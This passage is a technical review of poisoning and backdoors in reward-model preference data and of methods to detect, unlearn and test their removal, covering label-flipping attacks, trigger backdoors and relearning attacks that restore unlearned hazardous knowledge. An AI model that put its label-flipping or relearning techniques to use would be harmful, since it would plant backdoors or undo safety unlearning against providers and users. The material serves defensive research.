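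Fein and Aranguiz-Dias had less success with natural errors. They trained on about 8,500 pairs of short summaries and removed the 10 per cent with the most harmful influence. Accuracy rose by at most 1.5 points, which was not statistically significant on 1,000 test pairs. A label may also matter more in one training run than in another, and *f-INE* (2025) takes this randomness into account. It was tested on a language model fine-tuned on instructions, some of them poisoned to produce negative answers about Joe Biden. *f-INE* ranked more than 60 per cent of the poisoned instructions in its top fifth, compared with 44 per cent for an earlier method.

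### Searching for suspect features

*SAFER* looks for suspect labels using the reward model's internal features instead of its gradients. It extracts these features with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that represents the model's activations as combinations of a few features from a large dictionary. Many of the features correspond to recognisable concepts, such as refusal or discriminatory language.

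The researchers trained reward models with 1 and 3 billion parameters on about 102,000 preference pairs concerned with safety. Their autoencoder had 16,384 features, of which 64 could be active at once. They gave each feature a contrast score,

s = (activity on chosen answers − activity on rejected answers) / (sum of both activities + a constant),

and asked GPT-4o to rate how relevant the features with the strongest contrast were to safety. They kept 32 features with the top rating. A preference pair then scored high if its chosen answer had more of the safe features, and fewer of the unsafe ones, than its rejected answer.

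The researchers used the same ranking for both attack and repair. Flipping the 0.5 per cent of labels with the highest scores lowered the smaller model's safety benchmark score from 92.3 to 83.1, while its score for ordinary chat hardly changed. Random flips at the same rate did no damage. For repair, removing the 4 per cent of pairs with the lowest scores raised the smaller model's safety score to 94.2, compared with 93.0 for random removal, and raised the larger model's from 94.9 to 96.5. Removing more pairs gave smaller gains, probably because some of the low-scoring pairs were unusual but valid.

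*SAFER* did not test whether its ranking could find labels that someone else had flipped. The ranking should find flips by an attacker who used it to choose targets, as long as the features come from a model that the attack has not distorted. Swapping the chosen and rejected answers reverses the sign of a pair's score, so the flipped pairs would move from the top of the list to the bottom. The ranking would miss flips on subjects outside the 32 features.

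*Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) also uses sparse autoencoders, here to find the features behind unstable preferences. Its test cases include backdoored reward models in which a single meaningless token reverses the ranking of two answers. A provider that found the feature behind such a reversal would know the model was compromised, but would still have to trace the feature to particular labels before it could assemble a forget set.

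### When some of the poison stays hidden

Since detection is imperfect, the forget set will usually be incomplete. *Corrective Machine Unlearning* (Goel, Prabhu and colleagues, 2024) studies how to repair a model when its developers have found only some of the bad data. All its experiments used image classifiers.

In one experiment, the researchers put a small white patch on 500 training images, 1 per cent of the data set, and gave them all the same label. The trained classifier then assigned that label to other images with the patch. For each unlearning method, the researchers identified a random share of the poisoned images, from 10 to 100 per cent. Retraining without the identified images brought no improvement until the share reached about 80 per cent. With 70 per cent identified, 150 poisoned images remained, 0.3 per cent of the data, and the retrained classifier learned the backdoor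 again.

The likely reason is the lack of honest labels that contradict a backdoor, which also makes backdoors easy to plant. If the four poisoned labels in the fourteen-label example were the only ones on prompts with a trigger, removing three would leave one poisoned label unopposed, and training without regularisation would still push the preference for recklessness towards 100 per cent. On the original pair, where eight honest labels oppose the attacker, removing three of the four raises the preference for caution from 57 to 73 per cent, compared with 80 per cent if all four are removed.

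Goel and colleagues found a similar contrast. In a second experiment, they swapped the labels on half the cats and half the dogs, which left many correct labels to contradict the wrong ones. This time, retraining improved the classifier steadily as they identified more swaps.

*Mitigating Privacy Risk via Forget Set-Free Unlearning* (2026) points out that a retrained model is not the gold standard if the retained set still contains manipulated data. If a provider misses some poisoned labels, its unlearned model could match the retrained one exactly and still have a working backdoor. Withdrawn labels don't raise this problem, because the request itself defines the forget set.

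### Repair from a partial list

One method in Goel and colleagues' tests, Selective Synaptic Dampening, removed the patch backdoor with only 10 per cent of the poison identified. It compares how much each weight matters for the identified poison and for the rest of the data, then shrinks the weights that matter disproportionately for the poison. It does not train on the retained set, so it does not relearn the backdoor from the poison still hidden there. However, it reduced accuracy on clean images by an average of 9 points on the smaller benchmark and did not reduce the confusion between cats and dogs. The researchers' explanation is that a backdoor depends heavily on a few weights, while the effect of swapped labels is spread across many.

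*Potion* (Schoepf, Foster and Brintrup, 2024) improved this method with a steadier measure of each weight's importance and a new stopping rule. It dampens more and more weights until the classifier gives the attacker's label to only a fifth as many of the identified images as before. In the same kind of test, with between 10 and 100 per cent of the poison identified, it repaired 93.7 per cent of the poison on average and lowered accuracy by 1.4 points. The original method repaired 83.4 per cent, and retraining repaired 40.7 per cent. When given only one poisoned image, Potion repaired 68 per cent. Retraining did better only when all the poison was identified, repairing practically all of it, compared with 94.5 per cent for Potion.

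These results may carry over to a reward model with a fixed trigger in its prompts, but they are less likely to carry over to ordinary label flips. Schoepf and colleagues left swapped labels out of their experiments because, they argued, such examples have nothing in common that a method could unlearn. The classifier memorises each one separately, so finding some doesn't help find the others. That argument fits random flips in preference data, but it fits RankPoison less well because RankPoison's flips all favour longer answers and so share a pattern.

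One advantage of preference labels is that a provider who knows a label was flipped also knows the correct one. When Goel and colleagues planted a backdoor in a classifier of medical scans with only two possible labels, methods that push the model away from a wrong label did much better, because the other label had to be right.

In *Δ-Influence*, Li, Li and colleagues (2024) worked backwards from one test image that a poisoned classifier got wrong. They computed the influence of every training image on that error. Then they gave the test image a random label, altered it by blurring, rotating or recolouring it, and computed the influences again. These changes break the link between the poison and the error, so the influence of poisoned training images drops sharply. They added a training image to the forget set if its influence dropped this way under nearly all of the alterations.

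After retraining without the flagged images, attacks succeeded less than 5 per cent of the time in all six combinations of attack and data set. The next best detectors achieved this in three. Only 2 to 37 per cent of the flagged images were poisoned. Retraining still worked well despite these false alarms, but Selective Synaptic Dampening greatly reduced the model's accuracy. This difference matters for preference data if detectors there are as imprecise as Min and colleagues' results suggest.

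The share of poison that a provider must find also depends on the attack. One attack hid a faint pattern across the whole image, and Li and colleagues had to remove nearly all of its 500 poisoned images to stop it. They found only 19 per cent of the poisoned images in another attack, Witches' Brew, but removing those ended it. When they removed the other 81 per cent instead, the attack remained fully effective. Goel and colleagues' threshold of 80 per cent applies to poison identified at random, and a provider that finds the most influential examples may need to remove far fewer.

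For a reward model, the provider could start with a pair of answers that the model ranks wrongly, swap the preferred answer and paraphrase the text, then look for training labels whose influence drops sharply. Liu and colleagues use a related method to trace a policy's bad answers back to preference labels before unlearning them. However, the image results don't show how well Li and colleagues' test would work on text.

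### Records of who labelled what

Goel and colleagues suggest checking a random sample of labels by hand to find a representative subset of the poisoned ones. This finds only a small share of them unless the sample is very large. If 1 per cent of 100,000 labels are poisoned, a careful review of 5,000 labels would find about 50 of the 1,000 poisoned ones, or 5 per cent.

Records of where labels came from can extend such a list. If the provider records each label's rater account, time, contractor and batch, it can use one confirmed bad label to find every other label from the same source and remove them all, including those that look harmless. This works best against attacks like the one in *LLM Hypnosis*, where one user sends feedback repeatedly. An attacker who spreads the labels over many accounts would be harder to trace, and removing a whole batch also discards honest raters' labels.

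The useful records for detecting coercion are those about working conditions. A log of each rater's answer before and after the consensus meetings that the Guardian described would show who changed their answer, but not why. Complaints, payment records and inspections of contractors could reveal the reason. Goel and colleagues list tip-offs among the ways that developers learn of compromised data, and a tip-off may be the only warning that an accurate label was coerced.

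Such records can conflict with the raters' privacy. A provider that permanently strips identities from its labels protects the raters if the data leak, but it can no longer find a person's labels when that person withdraws them. The provider could instead replace each name with a code and store the list that matches codes to names separately from the training data. It could then still trace labels to a rater without showing names to everyone who uses the labels.

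## Do approximate unlearning methods remove the influence?

Approximate unlearning can weaken the effect of bad data using a small fraction of the compute needed for retraining, but in the strictest tests so far, on image classifiers and language models, no method has consistently matched a retrained model. Liu and colleagues applied unlearning directly to reward models, but measured only whether the policy's answers improved.

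### What each method does to the weights

Gradient ascent trains the model to raise its loss on the forget set. Further training continues ordinary training on only the retained set, in the hope of matching a retrained model. A combined method raises the loss on the forget set while lowering it on the retained set. Noisy training is further training with random noise added to every update to obscure any remaining influence of the forget set. Another method resets the last few layers to random values and retrains only those layers on the retained set.

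Selective Synaptic Dampening, which Goel and colleagues tested on poisoned classifiers, measures a weight's importance by the average squared slope of the loss with respect to that weight. If the weight's importance for the forget set exceeds its importance for the whole data set by more than a chosen factor, the method multiplies the weight by

λ × (importance for the whole data set) / (importance for the forget set),

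or leaves it alone if this number is above 1. The constant λ sets the strength of the dampening.

Adding a second preference pair to the fourteen-label example shows how these methods differ. On the original pair, w is 0.29 in the poisoned model and 1.39 in a retrained one. Suppose the attacker also adds labels favouring the reckless answer to a prompt that contains a trigger, and no honest label covers that prompt. Let v be the cautious answer's lead on that prompt. It starts at 0, and training on the poisoned labels lowers it to −3, which gives the reckless answer a probability of 95 per cent. In a retrained model, v would stay at 0.

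| Method | Ordinary pair: w starts at 0.29 and should reach 1.39 | Trigger pair: v starts at −3 and should reach 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | Passes 1.39 and keeps rising | Passes 0 and keeps rising |
| Further training on the retained set | Approaches 1.39 | Stays at −3 |
| Ascent and further training combined | Settles above 1.39 or keeps rising | Passes 0 and keeps rising |
| Noisy training | Fluctuates around 1.39 | Wanders at random from −3 |
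| Resetting both weights and retraining them | Reaches 1.39 | Returns to 0 |
| Dampening | Moves towards 0, if it moves | Moves towards 0 |

Resetting works perfectly here because the example has no layers below the reset ones. In a real reward model, those lower layers would keep whatever they had learned from the poisoned labels. Dampening can only shrink a weight, so it helps with the trigger but makes the ordinary pair worse. Goel and colleagues likewise found that dampening removed a backdoor but did not repair swapped labels.

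### Why gradient ascent has no stopping point

The loss on the forget set has no maximum, and gradient ascent takes longer steps as it overshoots because the slope for each poisoned label, σ(w), grows towards 1 as w rises. If each step adds a tenth of the slope, w reaches 1.37 after 16 steps and 4.5 after 50. At 50 steps, the model assigns a 99 per cent probability to caution being preferred, when the correct figure is 80 per cent.

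The provider therefore needs another signal for when to stop. On the ordinary pair, the retained labels supply one, because their loss falls until w reaches 1.39 and then rises. But no retained label depends on v, so their loss can't show when to stop unlearning the trigger. The two weights also need very different numbers of steps. The poisoned model fits the trigger labels so closely that their slope is only 0.05 at first, and v takes about 220 steps to reach 0, by which time w is about 22.

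Under the combined method, w settles on the ordinary pair only if ascent on the forget set makes up no more than one sixth of the objective. It settles at 1.39 when that share is 0.1 per cent and at 2.20 when it is 10 per cent.

In *Detect, Unlearn, Restore*, Thota and Nilizadeh (2026) used gradient ascent with an external stopping rule on poisoned language models for summarising documents. They allowed at most 50 small steps and checked the quality of summaries of 500 clean documents every ten steps. If quality fell below 95 per cent of its original level, they went back to the previous version of the model. They report that unlearning removed the attack's effect for 85 per cent of the poisoned examples on average and restored 94 to 96 per cent of the models' original tendency to paraphrase instead of copying.

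Their rule protects the model from serious damage, but a model can go past the retrained weights long before its ordinary performance suffers. In the fourteen-label example, the model agrees with eight of the ten retained labels at every positive value of w, so an accuracy check would never stop the ascent.

### The experiment on reward models

Liu and colleagues start with an unsatisfactory answer from the policy and look for the preference labels that led to it. They represent each answer by its features, which are the output of the reward model's last layer before the score. For every preference pair, they subtract the rejected answer's features from the chosen answer's. They then add pairs to the forget set, nearest first, until some weighted average of these differences matches the unsatisfactory answer's features as closely as the data allow.

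In one of their cases, the policy suggested leggings and a cropped sweater for a job interview at a coffee shop. The search led to a label favoring an answer that recommended leggings as casual wear. That label was reasonable for its own prompt, so the method's forget set can include honest labels that the reward model has applied too widely.

The researchers tested the method on dialogue, using 112,000 training pairs from a version of HH-RLHF, and on summaries, using 92,900 pairs from TL;DR. They used 40 per cent of each data set to train the reward model. The policies then answered 500 validation prompts. An open reward model, with a threshold set by human evaluation, marked 24 to 29 per cent of the answers as unsatisfactory. The search traced these answers to between 836 and 1,073 preference pairs, just over 2 per cent of the reward model's data.

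After gradient ascent on those pairs, the researchers trained the policy again to maximise the new reward on prompts with unsatisfactory answers. On the other prompts, a KL penalty kept it close to the original policy. The table shows how often GPT-4 preferred each policy's answers to those of the fine-tuned model from before reinforcement learning. The original policies were trained with PPO or ReMax, another reinforcement-learning algorithm.

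| Policy and task | PPO, original | PPO, after unlearning | ReMax, original | ReMax, after unlearning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-1.3B, dialogue | 68.0% | 78.5% | 66.9% | 76.1% |
| Pythia-2.8B, dialogue | 67.5% | 76.5% | 66.8% | 80.1% |
| Pythia-2.8B, summaries | 70.4% | 79.2% | 71.2% | 80.4% |
| Llama-2-7B, summaries | 68.4% | 72.5% | 67.9% | 78.1% |

All eight policies improved by 4 to 13 percentage points on prompts they had not trained on. But each improved policy had both extra training and a changed reward model, so the table doesn't show how much of the gain came from unlearning.

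The KL penalty was essential. Without it, the new policy won 84 to 92 per cent of comparisons with the original, as judged by GPT-4, on the prompts with unsatisfactory answers, but only 32 to 46 per cent over all 500 prompts. This implies that it won only about 13 to 29 per cent of comparisons on prompts that the original had answered well. Liu and colleagues attribute this to overfitting to the small set of unsatisfactory prompts. A reward model that gradient ascent had pushed too far could produce the same pattern, and the experiment can't separate the two causes.

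Gradient ascent removes the unwanted labels' contribution only approximately. The paper's rationale for the method is that training added these labels' gradients to the weights, so subtracting the gradients removes their contribution. However, the subtracted gradients are computed at the finished weights, and they differ from the gradients at the weights that training passed through. Training on the other labels also counteracted the effect of the unwanted ones, and the subtraction does not undo that.

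The paper does not include a comparison with a reward model retrained without the forget set, which would show how much these differences matter. Without it, the results are consistent with a reward model that has forgotten the labels, still carries part of their influence, or is now biased against them.

### Eight methods against known poison

Pawelczyk, Di and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks*, tested approximate unlearning under favourable conditions. They planted the poison themselves, so they could supply all of it as the forget set. Each method could use up to a tenth of the original training compute. Besides the six methods in the first table, they tried training only the last three layers further, and SCRUB, which trains a copy of the model to match the original's outputs on the retained set and diverge from them on the forget set.

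The experiments used ResNet-18, an image classifier, with the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, and GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, with 25,000 film reviews to classify as positive or negative. In most experiments, between 1.5 and 2.5 per cent of the training data was poisoned.

One attack altered images to lower the classifier's overall accuracy. With 1,250 poisoned images, accuracy was 69.6 per cent, compared with 89.2 per cent for the retrained benchmark. Ten rounds of further training on the retained set raised it to 86.7 per cent, closing 87 per cent of the gap. SCRUB raised it to 84.2 per cent, although the paper's text calls SCRUB a complete failure against this attack. Resetting the last three layers lowered accuracy to 43.3 per cent. Gradient ascent and the combined method each lowered it to 10 per cent, no better than guessing among ten classes.

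Further training did much worse against Witches' Brew, an attack that makes the classifier mislabel one chosen image. Further training kept overall accuracy high but removed little or none of the attack's effect. Gradient ascent removed some of the effect but lowered accuracy by well over 10 points. The attack had worked on only about 30 per cent of the chosen images, so only those could be used to test whether unlearning had succeeded.

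The experiment closest to preference poisoning used GPT-2. The researchers reversed the labels on 355 reviews that mentioned Disney, so that the model would misjudge other reviews containing the word. Preference labels can be reversed in the same way because they also have two possible values. None of the methods the researchers tried removed this backdoor. Resetting GPT-2's last three layers damaged its ability to generate text so badly that its test accuracy fell to zero.

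### A hidden signal that ordinary tests missed

The usual membership inference test flags records on which the model's loss is unusually low. Most of the eight methods seemed to pass this test, but that is no evidence that the model has forgotten the records, because Pawelczyk and colleagues found that, at a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent, the test could barely pick out the forget set even before unlearning.

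They designed a test with a stronger signal. Before training, they added faint random noise to 750 images and kept a record of it. After training, they took the clean version of each image and calculated g, the slope of the model's loss with respect to the image's pixels. The score for an image is

score = (g · ξ) / (ε × ‖g‖),

where ξ is the noise they had added to that image and ε is the noise's standard deviation. If the noise had no influence on the model, the scores follow a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. If training picked up the noise, the mean moves away from zero.

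In one run, the mean was 0.35 away from zero before unlearning and still 0.23 away after noisy training. A shift this small is weak evidence about any single image, but the average of 750 independent scores typically varies by only about 0.04 by chance, about a sixth of the remaining shift.

The next table gives results for a ResNet-18 trained on images of which 1.5 per cent carried noise. Without unlearning, the test detected 2.8 per cent of the noisy images at a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent. For a model with no trace of the noise, the two rates would be equal.

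| Method | Test accuracy | Noisy images detected |
|---|---|---|
| Retrained model | 89.9% | 1.0% (expected) |
| Further training | 90.2% | 2.8% |
| Further training, last three layers only | 90.2% | 2.7% |
| Resetting the last three layers | 88.8% | 2.6% |
| Ascent and further training combined | 85.0% | 2.4% |
| Gradient ascent | 62.1% | 1.8% |
| Noisy training | 87.3% | 1.5% |

Further training made the model as accurate as a retrained one but left the whole trace in place. This matters most for withdrawn labels, because an honest label that someone withdraws may do no harm to the model's behaviour, and the noise does almost none. Good behaviour after unlearning is therefore no evidence that the trace has gone.

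Noisy training removed about 70 per cent of the excess detection but lowered accuracy by 2.6 points. It was less reliable on GPT-2, where noise in 1.5 per cent of the reviews did not reduce detection at all. Noise in 2.5 per cent removed about three quarters of the excess but left accuracy 7 points below the retrained model's. The researchers also tried Selective Synaptic Dampening on ResNet-18 at many strengths. Stronger dampening eventually damaged the classifier, while much of the forget set stayed detectable.

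A tester could adapt the method to a reward model by adding noise to the numerical representation of an answer's words, as the researchers did for GPT-2. That would test whether the model had forgotten the text of a preference pair. Testing whether it had forgotten the label would be harder, because the method gets its power from inputs with thousands of dimensions and a label is a single choice between two answers.

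### Why the updates miss

Pawelczyk and colleagues suggest that these methods fail partly because poison moves the weights further than ordinary data do, so a method with limited compute may run out of steps before it has moved them back. To check, they trained only a final layer on top of ResNet-18's features. Removing 384 poisoned images changed that layer's weights much more than removing 384 random ones.

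They also suggest that poison moves the weights in directions that clean data don't affect. The trigger pair is an extreme case, because v stays at −3 no matter how long training on the retained set continues. They tested this with linear regression on artificial data, comparing 1,000 poisoned examples with 3,200 clean ones, a number chosen so both groups shifted the weights by the same distance. For the poisoned examples, the updates from clean data were nearly at right angles to the change unlearning required.

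Both experiments used models simple enough to have a single best set of weights, so they only suggest what might happen in deep networks. The experiment on direction also used the attack that lowers general accuracy, and further training mostly repaired the damage from that attack in ResNet-18. The two findings are compatible if accuracy can recover without the weights returning to their clean values. Direction can't explain why gradient ascent fails, because ascent uses the poison's own gradients. It fails because it has no stopping point and damages everything else the model has learned.

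If the same reasoning holds for reward models, the outcome should depend on the kind of bad label. In a linear reward model, honest labels on similar pairs move the weights along much the same line as a flipped label, so further training should gradually correct random flips, but it should do little to remove a backdoor whose trigger appears in no honest prompt. Newton-step removal, which uses the curvature of the loss to calculate how far to move the weights, avoids some of these problems in simple models.

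### Newer methods

*MUBox* (Li, Thuraisingham and Wei, 2025) compared 23 methods, including retraining, on image classifiers. In one test, the forget set was 1,000 random CIFAR-10 images, and the retrained model classified 90.1 per cent of them correctly. Most of the approximate methods that preserved accuracy on new images produced models that still classified 98 to 100 per cent of the forget set correctly, almost the same as the original model. Selective Synaptic Dampening lowered this figure to 52 per cent but also cut accuracy on new images from 93 to 50 per cent. Yet the weights it produced were as close to the retrained model's as those produced by another method, PGU, which kept accuracy on new images at 93 per cent. A provider therefore can't prove that unlearning worked by showing that the weights are close to a retrained model's. The comparison also covered poisoned data, where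 success varied greatly with the type of attack.

*RapidUn* (Zhao, Lin and Zhao, 2025) reports better removal from larger language models. Its method combines ascent on the forget set with further training, but weights each example by its estimated influence on the others. A poisoned example gets more weight in the ascent if it strongly affects other poisoned examples, and less if it also affects good ones.

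To test it, they added trigger phrases to about 10 per cent of a set of instructions and replaced the answers with irrelevant science fiction. They then ran unlearning with only about 40 of the 799 poisoned examples and three times as many clean ones, which is much harder than starting with the complete forget set, as Pawelczyk and colleagues did.

On Llama-3-8B, RapidUn reduced the attack's success rate from 84.4 to 15.3 per cent. Giving every example the same weight reduced it to 25.3 per cent, and retraining on the full clean data to 5.0 per cent. Training on the small clean sample alone left it at 86.0 per cent, as expected if clean data barely affect the weights behind the backdoor. On Mistral-7B, RapidUn reduced the success rate from 62.5 to 22.4 per cent, and retraining to 3.0 per cent.

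The gap was much wider on Alpaca-57k, a larger data set. RapidUn lowered the success rate by 29 percentage points, and retraining lowered it by 97. RapidUn took about 8 minutes, compared with 10 hours for retraining. A provider might reasonably use RapidUn to limit harm while retraining the model, but on this evidence it isn't a substitute for retraining.

Like gradient ascent, the method also has no built-in stopping point. By default it weights ascent and further training equally, which would make w rise without limit in the fourteen-label example. In practice, training ends after two passes through the data.

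Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that their tests measure behaviour and do not establish equivalence to retraining. Their method also uses low-rank adaptation, which adds matrices to the poisoned weights without changing the weights themselves. Anyone who removed those matrices would restore the original backdoor, without the brief further training that a relearning attack requires.

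## Can relearning or extraction bring a removed label back?

A relearning attack trains an unlearned model a little further and checks whether the old behaviour returns. In language models, this extra training often restores what approximate unlearning seemed to have removed. An extraction attack leaves the model unchanged and tries to infer a removed label, or the fact that someone supplied it, from the model's outputs or weights. Even if the deletion was exact, anyone who can compare the models from before and after it may be able to work out what the provider deleted.

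### Why relearning needs a control

A model never trained on the forget set can also learn the old behaviour from the relearning data, so the behaviour's return doesn't by itself prove that unlearning failed. *Source-Free Class Relearning* (2026) attacked image classifiers that had been retrained without one class of images and at first never recognised that class. One attack raised their accuracy on a typical missing class to 66 per cent on CIFAR-10 and 85 per cent on TinyImageNet, where the original classifier had reached 88 per cent. Another attack reached only 12 per cent on CIFAR-10. A tester who didn't know about the retraining could easily have concluded that the classifiers still retained information about the class.

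The tester therefore has to give the same further training to a control model retrained without the removed labels. A model that has retained the labels recovers them faster than the control does, or recovers more of those left out of the relearning data.

*UNO* (2025) compared unlearned image generators with a retrained control after one short relearning attack on each model. Every unlearned generator produced less of the forgotten class than the control on handwritten digits, but more on faces. The face result suggests that the unlearned generators retained some of what they were meant to forget. The digit result doesn't prove better forgetting, because a generator that resists relearning more than a retrained one still differs from the benchmark.

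*Spectral Unlearning* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested relearning in language models on the TOFU benchmark, which consists of questions and answers about invented authors. Models learn these facts in a short fine-tuning stage, so retraining a control takes little compute. The researchers unlearned a tenth of the data, then fine-tuned each model on a random tenth of what it was meant to forget. They measured how easily each model could complete a forgotten answer when given its start. This measure stayed low throughout for the retrained control but rebounded sharply for RMU, a common method that scrambles the model's internal activations on the data to be forgotten. Negative preference optimisation, which lowers the probability of the forgotten answers by a bounded amount, stayed close to the control when the researchers combined it with their own way of updating the weights.

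### Relearning from text that contains no answers

Hu, Kale and colleagues (2025) built BLUR, a benchmark with relearning data at three levels of relevance. For a model that had unlearned the Harry Potter books, the most relevant data described the character, the next set covered wizards and magic, and the least relevant was 20 paragraphs of Lorem ipsum placeholder text. More relevant text appeared to restore more of the forgotten material. Existing unlearning methods did much worse on BLUR than on earlier benchmarks, and simple gradient ascent often matched or beat newer methods.

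Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Benign Relearning*, traced much of that ordering to unequal training. BLUR tested each model after one pass through its data, so models trained on larger data sets received more updates. Recovery also rose and fell during training, so a single measurement could miss the peak. Yoon and colleagues gave every data set the same number of steps, measured recovery after each step and reported the highest value. Most of the advantage of relevant text disappeared. In the Harry Potter test, Lorem ipsum restored about as much as the other two sets. Lorem ipsum contains nothing about Harry Potter, so the restored answers must have come from information still in the weights.

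Their main experiment used a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model that had unlearned 10 of TOFU's 200 authors. The target questions asked for an author's full name. One relearning set contained other questions about the same authors, and some of its text included their names. The other contained questions asking for different authors' full names, worded like the target questions. The second set was more similar to the target questions, scoring 0.45 compared with 0.23 for the first, on a scale from 0 to 1 based on the number of character edits needed to turn one text into another.

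The similarly worded questions consistently restored more of the forgotten names than the questions about the same authors. After 50 steps of gradient ascent, the questions about the same authors restored nothing, while the similarly worded ones brought names back within a few updates. Pawelczyk and colleagues also tested SCRUB, which suppressed the names soonest, but the similarly worded questions restored them completely. Paraphrasing the forget set into varied forms before unlearning made the forgetting more durable.

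Preference pairs from one source tend to share a format too. If the finding carries over to reward models, a provider could undo the unlearning by continuing to train on new, honest labels.

### Resistance or collapse

A model may fail to relearn because it no longer works properly. Ataee and Triantafillou (2026), in *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE*, distinguished such failures from real resistance to relearning by measuring how much unlearning had changed the model on three kinds of text: the target material, related material it should keep, and general text. Their measure tracks how much each weight matters for a text, calculated much as in Selective Synaptic Dampening. They then attacked 11 unlearned versions of Llama-3.1-8B, using questions about hazardous biology and cybersecurity from the WMDP benchmark.

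| Effect of unlearning on the model | Methods | Accuracy regained on forgotten questions, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Almost no change | ATU, RSV, Obliviate | −0.2 to 0.6 |
| Large change on the target, little on general text | RMU, Adaptive-RMU, NPO, SimNPO, DPO | 5.9 to 30.2 |
| Large change on general text as well | Gradient ascent, gradient ascent with further training, LoKU+FILA | 0 to 1.2 |

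The models in the top and bottom rows would both pass a test that measured only recovery. Those in the top row had nothing to recover because they had not forgotten the material, while unlearning had damaged those in the bottom row too badly for them to recover. Relearning reversed the unlearning in the middle row, where the methods had seemed to work. Ataee and Triantafillou did not attack a retrained control, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the regained accuracy was new learning.

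Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, split the forget set to limit new learning. They unlearned the whole set, then trained the model again on 80 per cent of it and tested it on the other 20 per cent, choosing the split so that the two parts shared as little information as possible. Llama-3.1-8B originally answered 57.6 per cent of the cybersecurity questions correctly. RMU lowered this to 28.7 per cent, and relearning brought it almost all the way back, to 54.6 per cent.

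Their explanation is that a model's activations vary mostly along a few directions common to many texts. Unlearning mainly changes these directions, and training on similar text easily reverses the change, often by more than 90 per cent. They therefore removed these directions from the unlearning objective, so that unlearning had to change less widely shared ones. With this method and two existing techniques, the model scored 25.9 per cent after unlearning and 31.6 per cent after relearning. On biology questions, the scores were 22.8 and 26.4 per cent.

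Guessing would score 25 per cent on these questions, so the attack raised the model only slightly above chance on biology. There was again no retrained control, and a gain of a few points could reflect practice with this kind of question. Without the new technique, the same combination had left the model at 20.2 per cent on the cybersecurity questions, well below chance, so part of its later rise to 37.2 per cent only brought it back to chance. Accuracy below chance is also a trace of the removed knowledge, because a model that had never learned the answers would be expected to score near 25 per cent.

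### Claims of durable forgetting

Singh, Müller and colleagues (2025), in *Unlearning That Lasts*, describe their method, JensUn, as almost irreversible. It trains the model to reply "No idea" to the forgotten questions while keeping its other outputs the same. Their test used 100 questions about little-known historical facts, with dates, names or places as answers. A fact counted as forgotten only if the model failed on every paraphrase of the question. Before unlearning, the model, Llama-3.2-3B, knew 76 per cent of the facts by this standard.

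| Method and number of unlearning steps | Facts recalled after unlearning | After relearning on unrelated data | After relearning on the retained questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| JensUn, 400 steps | 1% | 3% | 3% |
| JensUn, 200 steps | 0% | 3% | 23% |
| RMU, 200 steps | 12% | 14% | 24% |
| Gradient ascent with further training, 200 steps | 2% | 51% | 53% |

After 200 steps of unlearning, JensUn had apparently removed every fact, but training on other questions about the same historical topics brought back almost a quarter of them. These facts must have stayed in the weights, since guessing a date or a name rarely succeeds. After 400 steps of unlearning, far fewer facts came back. When the researchers retrained a JensUn model on the forgotten answers for two of the five topics, its recall on the other three reached only 5 per cent after 200 steps of relearning and 15 per cent after 1,000.

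Such results also depend on how hard the attacker tries. *SAEs Can Improve Unlearning* (2025) found that relearning had almost no effect when the learning rate, which sets the size of each update, was a tenth of the one in its main experiments. *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* (2026) tested several well-known unlearning methods at many learning rates and found that none of the methods could prevent relearning. A provider that tested only one low rate could report resistance that a competent attacker would quickly overcome.

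Compression can bring forgotten material back without any training. Quantisation stores each weight with fewer bits. At 4 bits a weight can take only 16 values, so a small change made during unlearning may be lost in rounding. Singh and colleagues cite earlier work in which quantisation recovered knowledge that several methods had been used to unlearn, although JensUn withstood both 8-bit and 4-bit quantisation. Pruning, which sets some weights to zero, could have a similar effect if the unlearning depended on those weights. A tester should compress the retrained control in the same way, because compression changes any model's answers.

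### Running the test on a reward model

None of these experiments used a reward model. The test should transfer, but it cannot detect hidden retention if training adjusts only the final layer. The features below it are then fixed, so a model whose final-layer weights equal those of a retrained model computes the same scores, and further training changes both identically. Any hidden retention must therefore lie in features that the network learned from the removed labels.

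The trigger pair from the fourteen-label example shows how this could happen. The cautious answer's lead on that prompt is v = a × u, where u is the strength of a feature that detects the trigger and a is the final-layer weight on it. Suppose poisoning produced u = 3 and a = −1, so v = −3, while the retrained model has u = 0.3 and a = 0, so v = 0. If the provider sets a to 0 in the poisoned model, v also becomes 0, but u stays at 3.

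Now train only a, on one label for the reckless answer. Each step changes v by

−η × σ(v) × u²,

where η is the learning rate. With η = 0.1, the unlearned model gives the reckless answer a preference above 73 per cent after three steps. The retrained model needs about 300. Other prompts with the trigger rely on the same feature, so their scores move as well, even though the relearning data don't include them. In practice the difference would probably be smaller, because a language model already represents most words and tones before it sees any preference labels.

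To run the test, the tester divides the forget set into a small part for relearning and a larger part for measurement, keeping near-duplicates together. The unlearned and retrained models then get the same relearning pairs in the same order. *Contrastive Representation Shaping for LLM Unlearning* (2026) offers a workable schedule: relearn on 10 per cent of the forget set for 64 steps, and measure after 1, 2, 4, 8, 16, 32 and 64. On a reward model the quantity to follow would be

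excess recovery after t steps = P(unlearned, t) − P(retrained, t),

where P is the average probability that a model gives to the removed labels on the pairs left out of relearning. An excess that starts near zero and then grows is evidence of retention. The tester should repeat the comparison with several learning rates and random seeds, and check accuracy on retained pairs to rule out collapse.

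The starting point matters because an unlearned model that has overshot the retrained one also moves back quickly. In the fourteen-label example, gradient ascent took w to 4.5 after 50 steps, while the retrained value is 1.39. A label for recklessness pushes w down with a gradient of size σ(w), which is 0.99 for the overshot model and 0.80 for the retrained one. The overshot model therefore changes faster, even though a model with a single weight cannot store a hidden trace of the removed labels. Its w would still stay above the retrained model's at every step, so the excess recovery would remain negative.

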